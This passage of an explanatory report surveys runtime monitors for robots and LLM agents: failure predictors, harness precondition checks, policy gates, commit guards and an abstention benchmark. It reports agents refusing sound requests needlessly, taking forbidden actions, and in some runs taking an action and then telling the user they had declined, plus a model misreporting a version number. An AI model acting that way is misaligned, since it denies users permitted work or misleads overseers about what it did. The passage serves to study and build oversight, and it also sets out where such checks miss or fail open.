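To choose among these examples, the monitor looks for the moments whose checker values were closest to the current ones, adding up the differences across all checkers. An earlier version of the method, by Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, used the 15 nearest. If 40 seconds have elapsed, the planner expects 30 more, and a similar past moment had a scaling of 2, the predicted finishing time is

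40 + 30 × 2 = 100 seconds.

Each neighbour yields a prediction, and closer neighbours get more weight. The estimated probability of success is the total weight of the neighbours whose predictions fall within the time limit. Suppose there are only three neighbours, with scalings of 1, 2 and 4, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and predictions of 70, 100 and 160 seconds. With a limit of 150 seconds, the estimated probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The designer decides how low this probability may fall before the robot stops or calls for help.

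### Three case studies

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three robots. For the navigation robot, they varied the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and drift. They used 82 runs in two mazes for training and 82 runs in two other mazes for testing. The second robot moved through a simulated grid whose walls, permitted moves or rewards could differ from those the robot's software assumed. The third was a real Sawyer arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. It completed 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered the camera's settings in two-thirds of these 60 runs.

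The three studies measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The results are plotted as curves without stated values. In all three studies, the monitor separated successes from failures well by halfway through the time limit. For the navigation robot and the arm, alignment checkers did this much earlier than progress checkers, because an overhead camera can reveal many violations before they cause trouble. The grid robot could sense only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move before it found any violations.

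*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, tests a simplified version of the method on a simulated block-arranging task. The AUC was 0.916, and the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 8.6 percentage points on average. Both figures are rough because the test set had 19 runs and only seven failures. The study also used the monitor to produce explanations. In one example, the robot's estimated chance of success was 0.05, and the monitor calculated that it would have been 0.75 if the assumption labelled "setup grippable" had held. An operator could use this to decide what to fix first, but the calculation reflects patterns in past runs and doesn't prove that the fix would work.

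Mid-run changes exposed the weaknesses of each type of checker. When Cao and colleagues added camera noise after 60 seconds, the estimate based on alignment checkers fell immediately, while the one based on progress stayed high long afterward because the robot had started well. They then damaged a wheel more severely than in any training run. The checkers detected the violation, but the nearest past runs had milder damage, so the monitor kept predicting success while the robot drove in circles.

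In a test with the real arm, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker for moving objects malfunctioned, and the estimate based only on alignment wrongly stayed high for the full minute that the person kept moving blocks. When the monitor also used progress checkers, it predicted failure after 30 to 40 seconds.

The navigation robot's monitoring code had more than 2,700 lines, compared with about 1,100 for the software that drove it. Some of that work was unnecessary, since the sensor checkers alone distinguished successes from failures nearly as well as the full set. For learned policies, listing the assumptions to monitor is a greater obstacle than writing the code. All three robots used conventional planning software, whose designers could work out what it relied on. For a neural network, the list would have to come from audits and perturbation tests, and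 it would probably have more gaps.

### Predicting a failed grasp

A monitor can do without the list if it learns to recognise failures directly. Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, built one for grasping and attached it to a policy called ACT, which outputs its movements in chunks. The monitor treats the policy as a black box and works in four steps:

1. The trigger scans the upcoming chunk for the first command to close the gripper.
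2. When that command is at most 15 frames away, or half a second, the monitor anchors its prediction by taking the latest images from three cameras and the planned movements.
3. A world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, calculates what the cameras will show 30 frames later, half a second after the gripper closes. It predicts a summary of 384 numbers, not a picture. A simple classifier turns this summary into a failure score between 0 and 1.
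4. If the score is above the threshold for that task, the robot aborts before the gripper closes.

The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, which fits within the 33 milliseconds between frames. The world model learned from unlabelled recordings. Only the classifier needed grasps labelled as successes or failures, and about 250 per task were enough for training and tuning.

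When a robot aborts a grasp, there is normally no way to know whether the grasp would have failed. Zheng and colleagues therefore had the robot pause for five seconds after each alarm and then finish the grasp. They ran 50 new trials in each of four settings. Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a real failure, recall is the share of failures that raised an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful grasps that the monitor would have stopped.

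| Grasp | Failures in 50 trials | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 25 | 91.7% | 88.0% | 8.0% |
| Box | 22 | 75.9% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Pencil | 22 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 10.7% |
| Towel | 25 | 95.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |

These percentages come from small counts. The cup's false alarm rate is based on two alarms in 25 successful grasps, so the true rate could be as high as about 23%, at 95% confidence. The tests also didn't measure how reliably the trigger works. A trigger that detects the gripper closing won't start the monitor when the arm pushes an object with its gripper already closed.

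Zheng and colleagues compared ContactGuard with two existing failure detectors on the same recordings. FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs and flags behaviour that looks different from them, while SAFE learns from successes and failures. A third alternative was a simple classifier that received the current images and planned movements but had no world model. The table gives the AUC for each.

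| Monitor | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactGuard | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.904 |
| No world model | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| SAFE | 0.821 | 0.899 | 0.763 | 0.811 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.840 | 0.284 | 0.557 | 0.794 |

FAIL-Detect's score of 0.284 for the box is worse than guessing. It tended to rate successful approaches as more unusual than failed ones, so an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily a dangerous one. The comparison tests each detector at a single moment, half a second before the gripper closes, so it doesn't show how well FAIL-Detect or SAFE would do if they monitored a whole run.

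The world model made a clear difference for the cup and pencil but hardly any for the box and towel. To check that the monitor responds to the planned movements, the researchers kept the images from successful attempts but replaced the movements with those from failed attempts. The failure score rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task.

### Erratic and stalled policies

Many failures happen at moments that are harder to identify than the closing of a gripper. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that runs two detectors throughout a task. One detects erratic behaviour by comparing overlapping plans. For example, if a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again, the last eight movements of the first plan cover the same period as the first eight of the second. If these differ much more than they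 did in successful runs, the policy may be switching between incompatible ways of doing the task, and the robot could hit something. The other detector uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress.

A robot that smoothly moves its empty gripper to the basket would probably pass the consistency check, because its plans are consistent with each other. Only the progress check could catch this failure, and it can be slower because a stalled robot rarely needs to be stopped within a fraction of a second.

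Sentinel needs a description of the task and a set of successful runs, but no examples of failure. Agia reports that Sentinel detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. That figure is recall, so it doesn't show how many of the alarms were correct.

### When most alarms are false

The share of correct alarms depends on how often the robot fails. If b is the failure rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

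precision = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)].

Half of the cup trials failed, so b = 0.5. With r = 0.88 and f = 0.08, the formula gives the 91.7% in the table. A factory would need a much lower failure rate. If the policy improved until it failed only 2% of the time, while the monitor's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, 200 out of 10,000 grasps would fail and the monitor would catch 176 of them. It would also stop 784 of the 9,800 grasps that would have succeeded, so only 176 of the 960 aborts, about 18%, would be correct.

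At 2,000 grasps a day, the monitor triggers 192 aborts, about 157 of them false. If an operator spends a minute on each, the monitor takes up more than three hours of the operator's time a day to prevent about 35 failures. If the robot can back off and retry by itself in five seconds, all 192 aborts take only 16 minutes. A team could reasonably accept that delay for glass bottles, but perhaps not for plastic ones.

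At a 2% failure rate, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 1.8% for half of the aborts to be correct. Showing that a monitor meets this target takes 165 successful grasps with no false alarms, and the cup trials had only 25.

Developers can lower the false alarm rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more failures. Zheng and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise recall minus the false alarm rate, a rule that ignores how common failures are. They also trained the classifier as if successes and failures were equally frequent, so its score isn't the actual probability of failure. Even if the score were accurate when half of grasps fail, a score of 0.9 would mean only about a 16% chance of failure when 2% of grasps fail. Anyone who installs such a monitor on a better policy should choose the threshold again, based on the new failure rate and how serious each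 kind of mistake is.

### Relaxing an assumption that has failed

Some monitors can do more than stop the robot because they use a formal specification of the task. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a method that lets a robot change its assumptions and continue. The computed weakest assumptions described earlier can also serve as a monitor, but the one for the taxiing aircraft could only abort.

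In the paper's introductory example, a robot has to drive from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. The obstacle stands in the walkway, and the specification assumes that it won't move. The robot's only driving skill takes it through the aisle, but the obstacle moves there before the robot sets off.

At every step, the monitor compares the previous state, the robot's action and the new state with each assumption. When it finds a violation, it ends the current skill and relaxes the assumption:

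new assumption = old assumption OR the change just observed.

The software then tries to synthesise a new plan guaranteed to complete the task under the weaker assumption. No such plan exists here because the only route is blocked. A repair program therefore alters the existing skill until it finds a version that would solve the problem, in this case driving through the walkway. A motion planner then works out the movements. If the repair program finds no such skill, the robot stops and the user receives an explanation.

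Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the method on a mobile robot that carried a cup between tables. When somebody moved a stone onto the spot where the robot was about to put a block, relaxing the assumption took 0.4 seconds, finding a new skill took 16 seconds and synthesising the plan took 1.1 seconds. This was a single run with three staged violations, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it succeeds. A motion-capture system supplied the objects' positions, and a person indicated by keyboard whether the cup was full, which avoided most of the errors that ordinary cameras make.

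The relaxation permits the observed change only when every recorded fact about the scene and the robot's action is the same as before, so if the stone moves again while the cup is somewhere else, the monitor will report another violation. If a sensor error makes the monitor record that the stone moved when it didn't, the monitor will permanently add that event to the list of things the environment can do.

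### Assumptions in spoken instructions

Users' requests to robots also presuppose facts, just as requests to LLM agents do. "I'm thirsty. Pass me the water" presupposes that there is water in the cup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, propose checking such assumptions before the robot takes its first irreversible action. They look for five kinds of mismatch between an instruction and the world:

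- a physical obstacle, such as a toy that is too big for the cup;
- a missing earlier step, such as placing an object before grasping it;
- a flaw in the instruction's logic, such as using water on an electrical fire;
- a breach of a social rule, such as entering a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign;
- a conflict between users, such as a parent and child who disagree about the television.

A language model first lists the assumptions behind the instruction and requests evidence for each. The robot then gathers that evidence from its own sensors, connected devices or records of permissions. For example, it can weigh an opaque cup. In a second call, the model revises its list, keeping only the mismatches the evidence supports. Depending on the mismatch, the robot might ask a question, refuse, add a missing step or suggest an alternative. If the cup is too light, the robot offers to add water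 or bring another drink.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten scenes five times each, with small variations, and compared the results with the judgments of three human annotators. The system identified the right type of mismatch in 44 of 50 trials and made the right decision about intervening in 43. Four of the system's six trials with unexpected output involved conflicts between users. A language model that answered without gathering evidence identified the right mismatch in 23 trials and made the right decision in 21. A better language model would probably close part of this gap, but reasoning alone cannot determine how much water is in an opaque cup.

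Most of the scenes were designed to contain a mismatch, so the results are weak evidence of how often the system would interrupt a sound request. By the same base-rate formula, if one instruction in 50 rests on a false assumption, most of the instructions a system questions will be sound, even if it questions only 8% of sound instructions.

### After the robot stops

ContactGuard can prevent a bad grasp but can't then complete the task, which Zheng and colleagues leave to a separate recovery system. Stopping before contact makes recovery easier because the object is still upright and in its original place, unlike in many of the failure states in LIBERO-Recover.

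Running the policy again may not help. The cameras will show nearly the same scene, the policy may plan nearly the same grasp, and the monitor may stop it again. Identical images produce identical scores, so the monitor could stop the same sound grasp repeatedly. These false alarms are not independent; if they were, an 8% rate would stop only 0.64% of sound grasps twice in a row. A retry should change something, for example by backing the arm away and approaching from another side. The robot also needs to call a person after a set number of retries.

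All of this assumes that the robot is safe once it has stopped, which is itself an assumption about the environment. It is usually true for ContactGuard, because the gripper is open and empty. But an arm that stops while holding a bottle has to keep gripping it, and a suction gripper that loses power will drop it. A car that stops in a live freeway lane creates a new hazard. Shutting down the Mars Polar Lander's engines was the right response to a touchdown, but doing so at 40 metres would have destroyed the spacecraft, and a lander cannot pause its descent while somebody investigates.

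The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop for machines: one cuts the power immediately, one brakes under control and then cuts the power, and one brakes and leaves the power on. A robot arm holding a bottle may need to stop with the power on, but if its motor controller is faulty, it may need the power cut immediately.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough. An arm that moves at speed v and slows down at rate a travels v² / (2a) while braking. It stops before contact only if

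monitor's delay + v / (2a) < time until contact at speed v.

ContactGuard has a delay of 0.022 seconds and gives half a second of warning. An arm that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.27 seconds of warning, including the delay, when it moves at 1 metre per second, so it stops in time. At 2 metres per second it needs 0.52 seconds, so it touches the object before it stops.

A stopped robot may also be unable to start again. In another part of the demonstration by Meng and Kress-Gazit, the cup became empty while the robot was carrying it between two areas. The monitor ended the driving skill halfway, in a region where none of the robot's existing skills could begin. The robot could continue only after the repair program devised two new skills, which took 10.7 seconds.

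Stopping is therefore best treated as a skill with its own preconditions and its own entry in the assumption register. Developers can test it by deliberately triggering stops at the riskiest moments, such as when the arm is carrying a bottle over a conveyor.

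## Runtime precondition checks for LLM agents

An LLM agent is usually easier to stop than a robot arm, because its commands have no effect until another program, often called a harness, runs them and returns the results. Developers can make the harness check a command's assumptions before running it. Some assumptions follow from the command itself, such as that a file it opens exists. Others depend on a company's rules or on what an earlier command did, and these are harder to test.

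### Following one import

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, describe a checker of this kind for coding agents. If N(a) is the set of conditions that an action a needs, and s is the state of the files and software just before it runs, the false assumptions behind the action are

H(a, s) = { c ∈ N(a) : c is false in s }.

The harness should question the action whenever this set is not empty.

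Suppose an agent wants to reproduce a bug by running `python reproduce.py`, and the script contains the line `from dvc import DVC`. This line tells Python to load a package called dvc and take an object named DVC from it. StateMirror handles the command in four stages:

1. It normalizes the action into a standard record of the command, its parameters and the current folder. Because the command runs a script, StateMirror also reads the script and adds its code to the record.
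2. It extracts predicates. Parsing the code reveals the import without running it, and the import needs two things to be true: importable(dvc) and symbol_defined(dvc, DVC). The command also needs file_exists(reproduce.py).
3. It probes the surroundings without changing anything. The script and the package exist, but the package's main file neither defines DVC nor passes it on from another file, so symbol_defined(dvc, DVC) is false.
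4. It reports the false predicate. The harness can then hold the command and ask the agent for a replacement. Without the check, the script would have stopped with an import error.

The predicates depend on the operation. Reading a file requires that the file exist, while creating one requires only that its parent folder exist. Tools have requirements too. One agent typed `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool treats the second argument as a file name, so StateMirror looked for a file called 100 and found none.

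A command doesn't always show what the agent meant by it. In the Gemini CLI incident, each move could be read as a rename, which requires only that the parent folder exist, so a check based on the command alone might have allowed it. StateMirror also omits any predicate it can't infer from the text and passes any predicate its probes can't resolve.

### How often coding agents assume something false

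Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 recorded runs in which SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, tried to fix bugs in Python projects. Two researchers judged each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 of the 120,801 tool calls rested on a false assumption, and 43.9% of runs contained at least one such call. The false assumption was about files or folders in 43.3% of these calls and about Python packages or names in 41.9%. Most of the rest misused a tool's arguments.

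Agents that recovered took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to reach a corrected command that worked. In 30.3% of the cases the researchers traced, the agent never retried the command.

False assumptions appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, but failed runs were longer, averaging about 30 calls versus 16. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%. The sample had more than four failed runs for every successful one, which raised the overall rate to 43.9%.

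The agents in these runs are old. The runs come from a collection of 80,036 that became public in 2024 and is described in Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. When Shan and colleagues attached StateMirror to SWE-agent for a new test on 385 tasks, it gave 50 warnings in 3,829 actions, and 46 of the actions it warned about failed. Those 46 failures are 1.2% of actions, or perhaps 1.7% allowing for the errors StateMirror misses, compared with 7.9% of calls in the older runs. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

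### What the checker catches

The main accuracy test used 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Of these actions, 1,401 relied on a false assumption. StateMirror found 1,011 of them and gave 64 false warnings, for a precision of 94.0%, a recall of 72.2% and an F1 score of 0.817. The median check took 1.50 milliseconds, but one in twenty took more than 300 milliseconds.

Most of the performance gain came from inspecting the actual files. A version that flagged every extracted predicate without probing had a precision of only 57.9%. Three language models judged each action from a summary of the project, and the best of them had an F1 score of 0.604 and took a median of nearly 18 seconds.

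Of the 390 misses, 288 arose before StateMirror probed anything, because it either failed to extract the condition from the code or command or lacked the contents of a file it needed. For example, a file name among the arguments of a library function is easy to overlook. In runs that ended successfully, recall was only 53.2%, because more of the errors involved objects or temporary files that exist only while a program runs.

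The 64 false warnings came from 1,107 sound actions, a false alarm rate of 5.8%. If that rate applied in ordinary use, where false assumptions are rare, most warnings would be wrong. In the new test, only 4 of the 50 warnings were unconfirmed. The false alarm rate was probably higher in the accuracy test because its sound actions were difficult cases, which the researchers had collected for their resemblance to failures.

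To measure the savings, the researchers took 79 runs in which StateMirror had found a false assumption, replayed each up to the command that relied on it, blocked that command and let the agent continue. Average time fell by 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and token use fell by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. The 79 runs came from a set of 475, so if the other runs took about as long, the time saved over the whole set was under 3%.

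### Business rules that a tool does not enforce

A missing file produces an error, but a forbidden refund may go through without one. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent looks up an order, checks the return policy and tries to issue a refund. A monitor blocks the refund because the order's return status is "not_shipped" and the policy requires "received". A payment tool that checked only the order number and the amount would have issued the refund.

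Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a tool policy-permissive if it will carry out an action that policy forbids. They studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of tau-bench, where a tool will cancel a booking even if the airline's policy forbids it. With an agent based on gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

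Their remedy is a set of deterministic gates, small programs that read the database before each change and either allow the change or reject it with a reason, without using a language model. Four gates covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records the agent hadn't read. Across 50 tasks with five runs each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the test with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. For gpt-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

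The researchers also counted false blocks, where a gate rejects a change that the benchmark's reference solution makes. The table includes a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, which they tested but left out of the main set.

| Gate | Blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage must match the allowance | 42 | 40 |
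| Basic-economy rules | 18 | 3 |
| Passenger count must not change | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It gives the same answer every time, which makes the error easy to reproduce but no less harmful. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. It also works when users misstate the facts, because it checks the booking rather than the user's account of it. In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

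A blocked agent may still fail its task. In another task, the same gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and it failed all five runs. Gates also add little where the tools already enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks with such tools, the success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a change within the noise, and a bug in the gates explained much of the drop. A developer who controls the tool should therefore put the rule in the tool itself.

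### Actions that time out or partly succeed

An agent also assumes that a tool's reply describes what happened. A payment request can time out after the payment has gone through, and an agent that tries again will then pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulates four such faults: a reply lost after the action has taken effect, a change that isn't visible yet, an action that only partly succeeds, and a conflict with a change somebody else has just made.

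Their wrapper around each tool responds to an unclear reply by checking a postcondition, a statement that should be true if the action worked. For an invoice, the postcondition is

the row exists AND its invoice number matches AND its amount matches.

Checking only that the row exists would miss an invoice with the wrong amount. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the action only if the result is false. Each attempt also carries the same idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

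The main test had 300 runs, with 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, the wrapper raised success in setting up a customer account from 64% to 100% and reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. For recording an invoice, that share fell from 76% to 20%, while success was already 96% without the wrapper. Duplicates can remain because the wrapper may read outdated data that doesn't show a completed action.

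In a separate comparison, agents that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs, agents that checked but never retried in about 80%, and the full method in about 72%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking first, since each retry could create a duplicate.

Mansoor and colleagues' design could produce false blocks, though they don't report a rate. They compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time, so if a customer deliberately orders two identical gift cards a moment apart, the server might treat the second order as a repeat of the first.

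The researchers wrote each task's postconditions by hand, and these can be incomplete too. The customer task requires exactly one welcome message, but its published postcondition checks only the customer's status and activation date, so a wrapper that used it would accept an activation that had sent three messages.

### Changes between the check and the action

Even a correct check describes only the moment at which it ran. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and g is the time between reading the state and acting on it. The chance that at least one change falls in that gap is

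1 − e^(−λg).

A slow check may be out of date by the time it finishes. If changes occur once every ten seconds on average, the chance of one occurring during StateMirror's median checking time of 1.5 milliseconds is 0.015%. If a language model takes 17.7 seconds to judge the same action, the chance is 83%.

Developers can prevent changes between the check and the write by combining both in one database operation, such as "promote this snapshot if it is still valid". Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several of these commit guards. In their example, an agent reads that a data snapshot is valid, at version 17, and prepares to promote it to live use, but something changes before the write.

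| Change before the write | Guard against any change | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| Audit record updated, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Monitoring note added elsewhere, version stays 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

The predicate guard ignores version numbers and tests only the listed conditions for a safe promotion.

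The researchers tested 16 operations, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access, on a real PostgreSQL database. When they forced a change between a separate check and the write that followed, the write was unsafe in 45.5% of all decisions, the same rate as with no check. None of the three guards allowed an unsafe write across 3,520 decisions per guard. When the change was harmless, which was tested 1,600 times, the guard against any change still blocked the write in 100% of cases, the version guard in 80% and the predicate guard in none.

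The forced changes represent a worst case. When changes arrived at random, a separate check just before the write left at most 0.2% of attempts unsafe, compared with up to 66.0% with no check. The combined operation is still the better choice where a database supports it because it was faster, with a median time of 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for the separate check and write.

The harness should record which version the agent read, rather than rely on the model to report it. When the version guard used the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals, and some of the wrong numbers happened to match the new version.

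The predicate guard's perfect record applies only to the conditions on its list. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that weren't on the list, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and the guard missed all five. The version guard caught three of them because those changes altered the same database row. A crude guard like this blocks many harmless changes, but it can catch violations of unwritten assumptions that a precise guard misses.

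A missing condition can also be hard to add correctly. The list of jobs that use a file is in a different table from the file itself. The researchers added a check of that table to the delete command, and it worked if the new use was already recorded. But when the deletion overlapped with the recording of a new use, the command deleted a file in use in all 100 trials. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record before accessing either table.

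Agents retried unsafe actions less often when the block notice named the failed condition and gave its current value. They tried the unsafe action again after 1.6% of these blocks, compared with 48.2% when the notice said only that the version had changed and came with a possibly outdated copy of the data.

### Conditions that need judgment

All of these checks require a condition that a program can evaluate. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many conditions qualify. It describes agent workflows as steps with preconditions and postconditions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The 12 workflows, for fixing software and answering questions about research papers, had 1,460 predicates in total. Lean or an ordinary program could check 1,302 of them (89%), and the other 158 needed a language model's judgment.

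A program can check whether an agent wrote the specified text to the specified file, but deciding whether there is enough evidence that a bug fix is comprehensive takes judgment. The count covers checks before deployment and on recorded runs, so it shows what could be checked, not how well a monitor would check it during a live run.

The remaining 11% still amounts to about 13 predicates per workflow. If a model had an independent 95% chance of judging each one correctly, it would get all 13 right in only about half of its attempts. Some of these predicates also matter more than most because they concern the quality of the work.

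Developers can sometimes have a person make the judgment and a program check that the person has made it. For example, a shop's gate can't determine whether a photo shows shipping damage, but it can block the refund until an employee records that it does. The shop then assumes that employees look at the photo, and this assumption should have its own entry in the register.

### Who writes the rules, and what happens when one is missing

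StateMirror's extractors, which programmers wrote once for each kind of command, derive conditions from every new command. Business rules aren't in the command, so somebody has to supply them. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand from the airline's policy. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model does most of this work. It reads each sentence of a policy, chooses a condition from a list that a person prepared, and names the tools the condition applies to. An ordinary program then looks for rules that can't work.

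That program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that do the authenticating, so no user could ever have been authenticated. The program exempted the lookups, but the repaired rule could still accept the wrong person if a lookup omits a second customer with the same name.

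Other errors appear only when the rules run. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught this by replaying the rules on recordings of successful conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

With the finished rules, the share of changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made far fewer changes overall (116 instead of 353) but almost as many permitted ones (113 instead of 119). These figures count only violations of rules that the researchers had encoded for scoring.

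Replaying conversations exposes rules that block too much, but it doesn't reveal missing rules. Language models seem more likely to omit rules than to invent wrong ones. Yu and colleagues cite results from another system, AgentSpec, whose model-written rules for robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) found that models' postconditions for computer code were also more often correct than complete, and that generating more of them did not eliminate the difference.

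Records of past runs can fill in some of what documentation omits. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had models infer the preconditions and effects of 100 invented tools. A filter using the best model's descriptions offered the correct next tool in 84.1% of steps when the model saw only documentation, and in 100% when it also saw recorded runs. For example, a calendar search might be documented as returning a list of events, while the recordings show that it also supplies the identifier needed to update one. But most of the recordings were of successful runs, which can hide a precondition, as the toy gripper's demonstrations did.

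If no rule states an assumption, the harness can't check it and the command runs. The log may make matters worse by showing that the command passed every check. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes executable rules as a specification of a policy, not a proof that the policy is complete. It recommends measuring which rules the tests exercise, deliberately altering rules to see whether a test fails, and having people who didn't write the rules devise scenarios.

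Developers must also decide what happens when a check returns no result. StateMirror lets the command through, as do the airline gates if one of them crashes. In *NOMOS*, when the relevant fact is missing, a rule that requires something blocks the command, while a rule that forbids something lets it through. Letting commands through is reasonable when the agent is only reading files. For irreversible changes, a harness could block every tool until someone has listed its preconditions. Each new tool would be wrongly blocked at first, which would prompt the developer to write the missing list, but this would not reveal that an existing list is incomplete.

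## Training systems to abstain or ask

A harness can block a command only if somebody has written a rule that covers it. Developers can also train the model to abstain, which means declining to act, asking a question or handing the task over when the conditions for acting are not met. A trained model can react to conditions that are hard to express in code, such as whether a request is ambiguous. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will react to them, and it can make the model refuse sound requests.

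### The act-or-ask threshold

Suppose a right action is worth b, a wrong one loses L, and asking costs a. If the action is right with probability p, acting is worth p × b − (1 − p) × L on average, and asking is worth −a. Acting is therefore the better choice only if

p > (L − a) / (b + L).

For b = 1, L = 20 and a = 0.5, the threshold is 19.5 / 21, or about 0.93. If L is only 1, because the user can easily correct a mistake, the threshold falls to 0.25.

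In this formula, the task ends when the agent asks a question. If the user answers and the agent then completes the task correctly, asking is worth b − a, and the threshold becomes 1 − a / (b + L), or about 0.98. An agent whose user replies within seconds should therefore ask more often than one that works overnight.

An agent can get this decision wrong by misjudging p or by applying the wrong threshold. These errors need different remedies, because making the agent less willing to act does not help it tell sound requests from unsound ones.

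### How often agents stop when they should

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail of the request, the tools or the surroundings, and the agent should act on one and abstain on the other. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always abstains scores zero.

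| Reason to abstain | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | "Send the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | A flight out of Paris on the day the user travels there | 33% |
| High-stakes action | Posting the user's salary in a company channel | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | A Slack message, with only email tools available | 67% |
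| Critical tool failure | A necessary tool always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Emergent risk | A temporary folder contains files marked "do not delete" | 55% |

The agent can recognise the first five from the request and the list of tools, but the last three appear only once it starts using the tools.

An agent counts as abstaining only if it ends with an explicit refusal or question and, when the request was to change something, hasn't made the change. Stopping silently doesn't count, because the user learns nothing from it. A failed tool is a reason to abstain only if no other tool can do the job.

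GPT-5.4 generated the tasks from examples in eight existing benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. A program then confirmed that the sound version of each task could run from start to finish. Three people reviewed 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

The next table shows percentages for seven of the models. The last column is the share of sound tasks that each model refused or questioned. For four of the models, these values are estimated from the study's published statistics.

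| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 65 | 59 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76 | 79 | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87 | 61 | 53 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 82 | 62 | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 44 | 40 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 | 43 | 37 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 52 | 33 | 12 |

The top two models, Opus and Gemini, have almost the same score, but Opus refuses three times as many sound requests and Gemini misses more unsound ones. A shop that can easily reverse mistakes might prefer Gemini, while a bank might prefer Opus. Each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few points are unreliable. Newer models may do better, as they did when a search returned two matching records.

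Across all 17 models, agents abstained properly in about 60% of the cases where they should have. In another 18%, they took no forbidden action but gave no explanation. In 20% they took the forbidden action, and in nearly 3% they took it and then told the user they had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

### Missing tools and missing details

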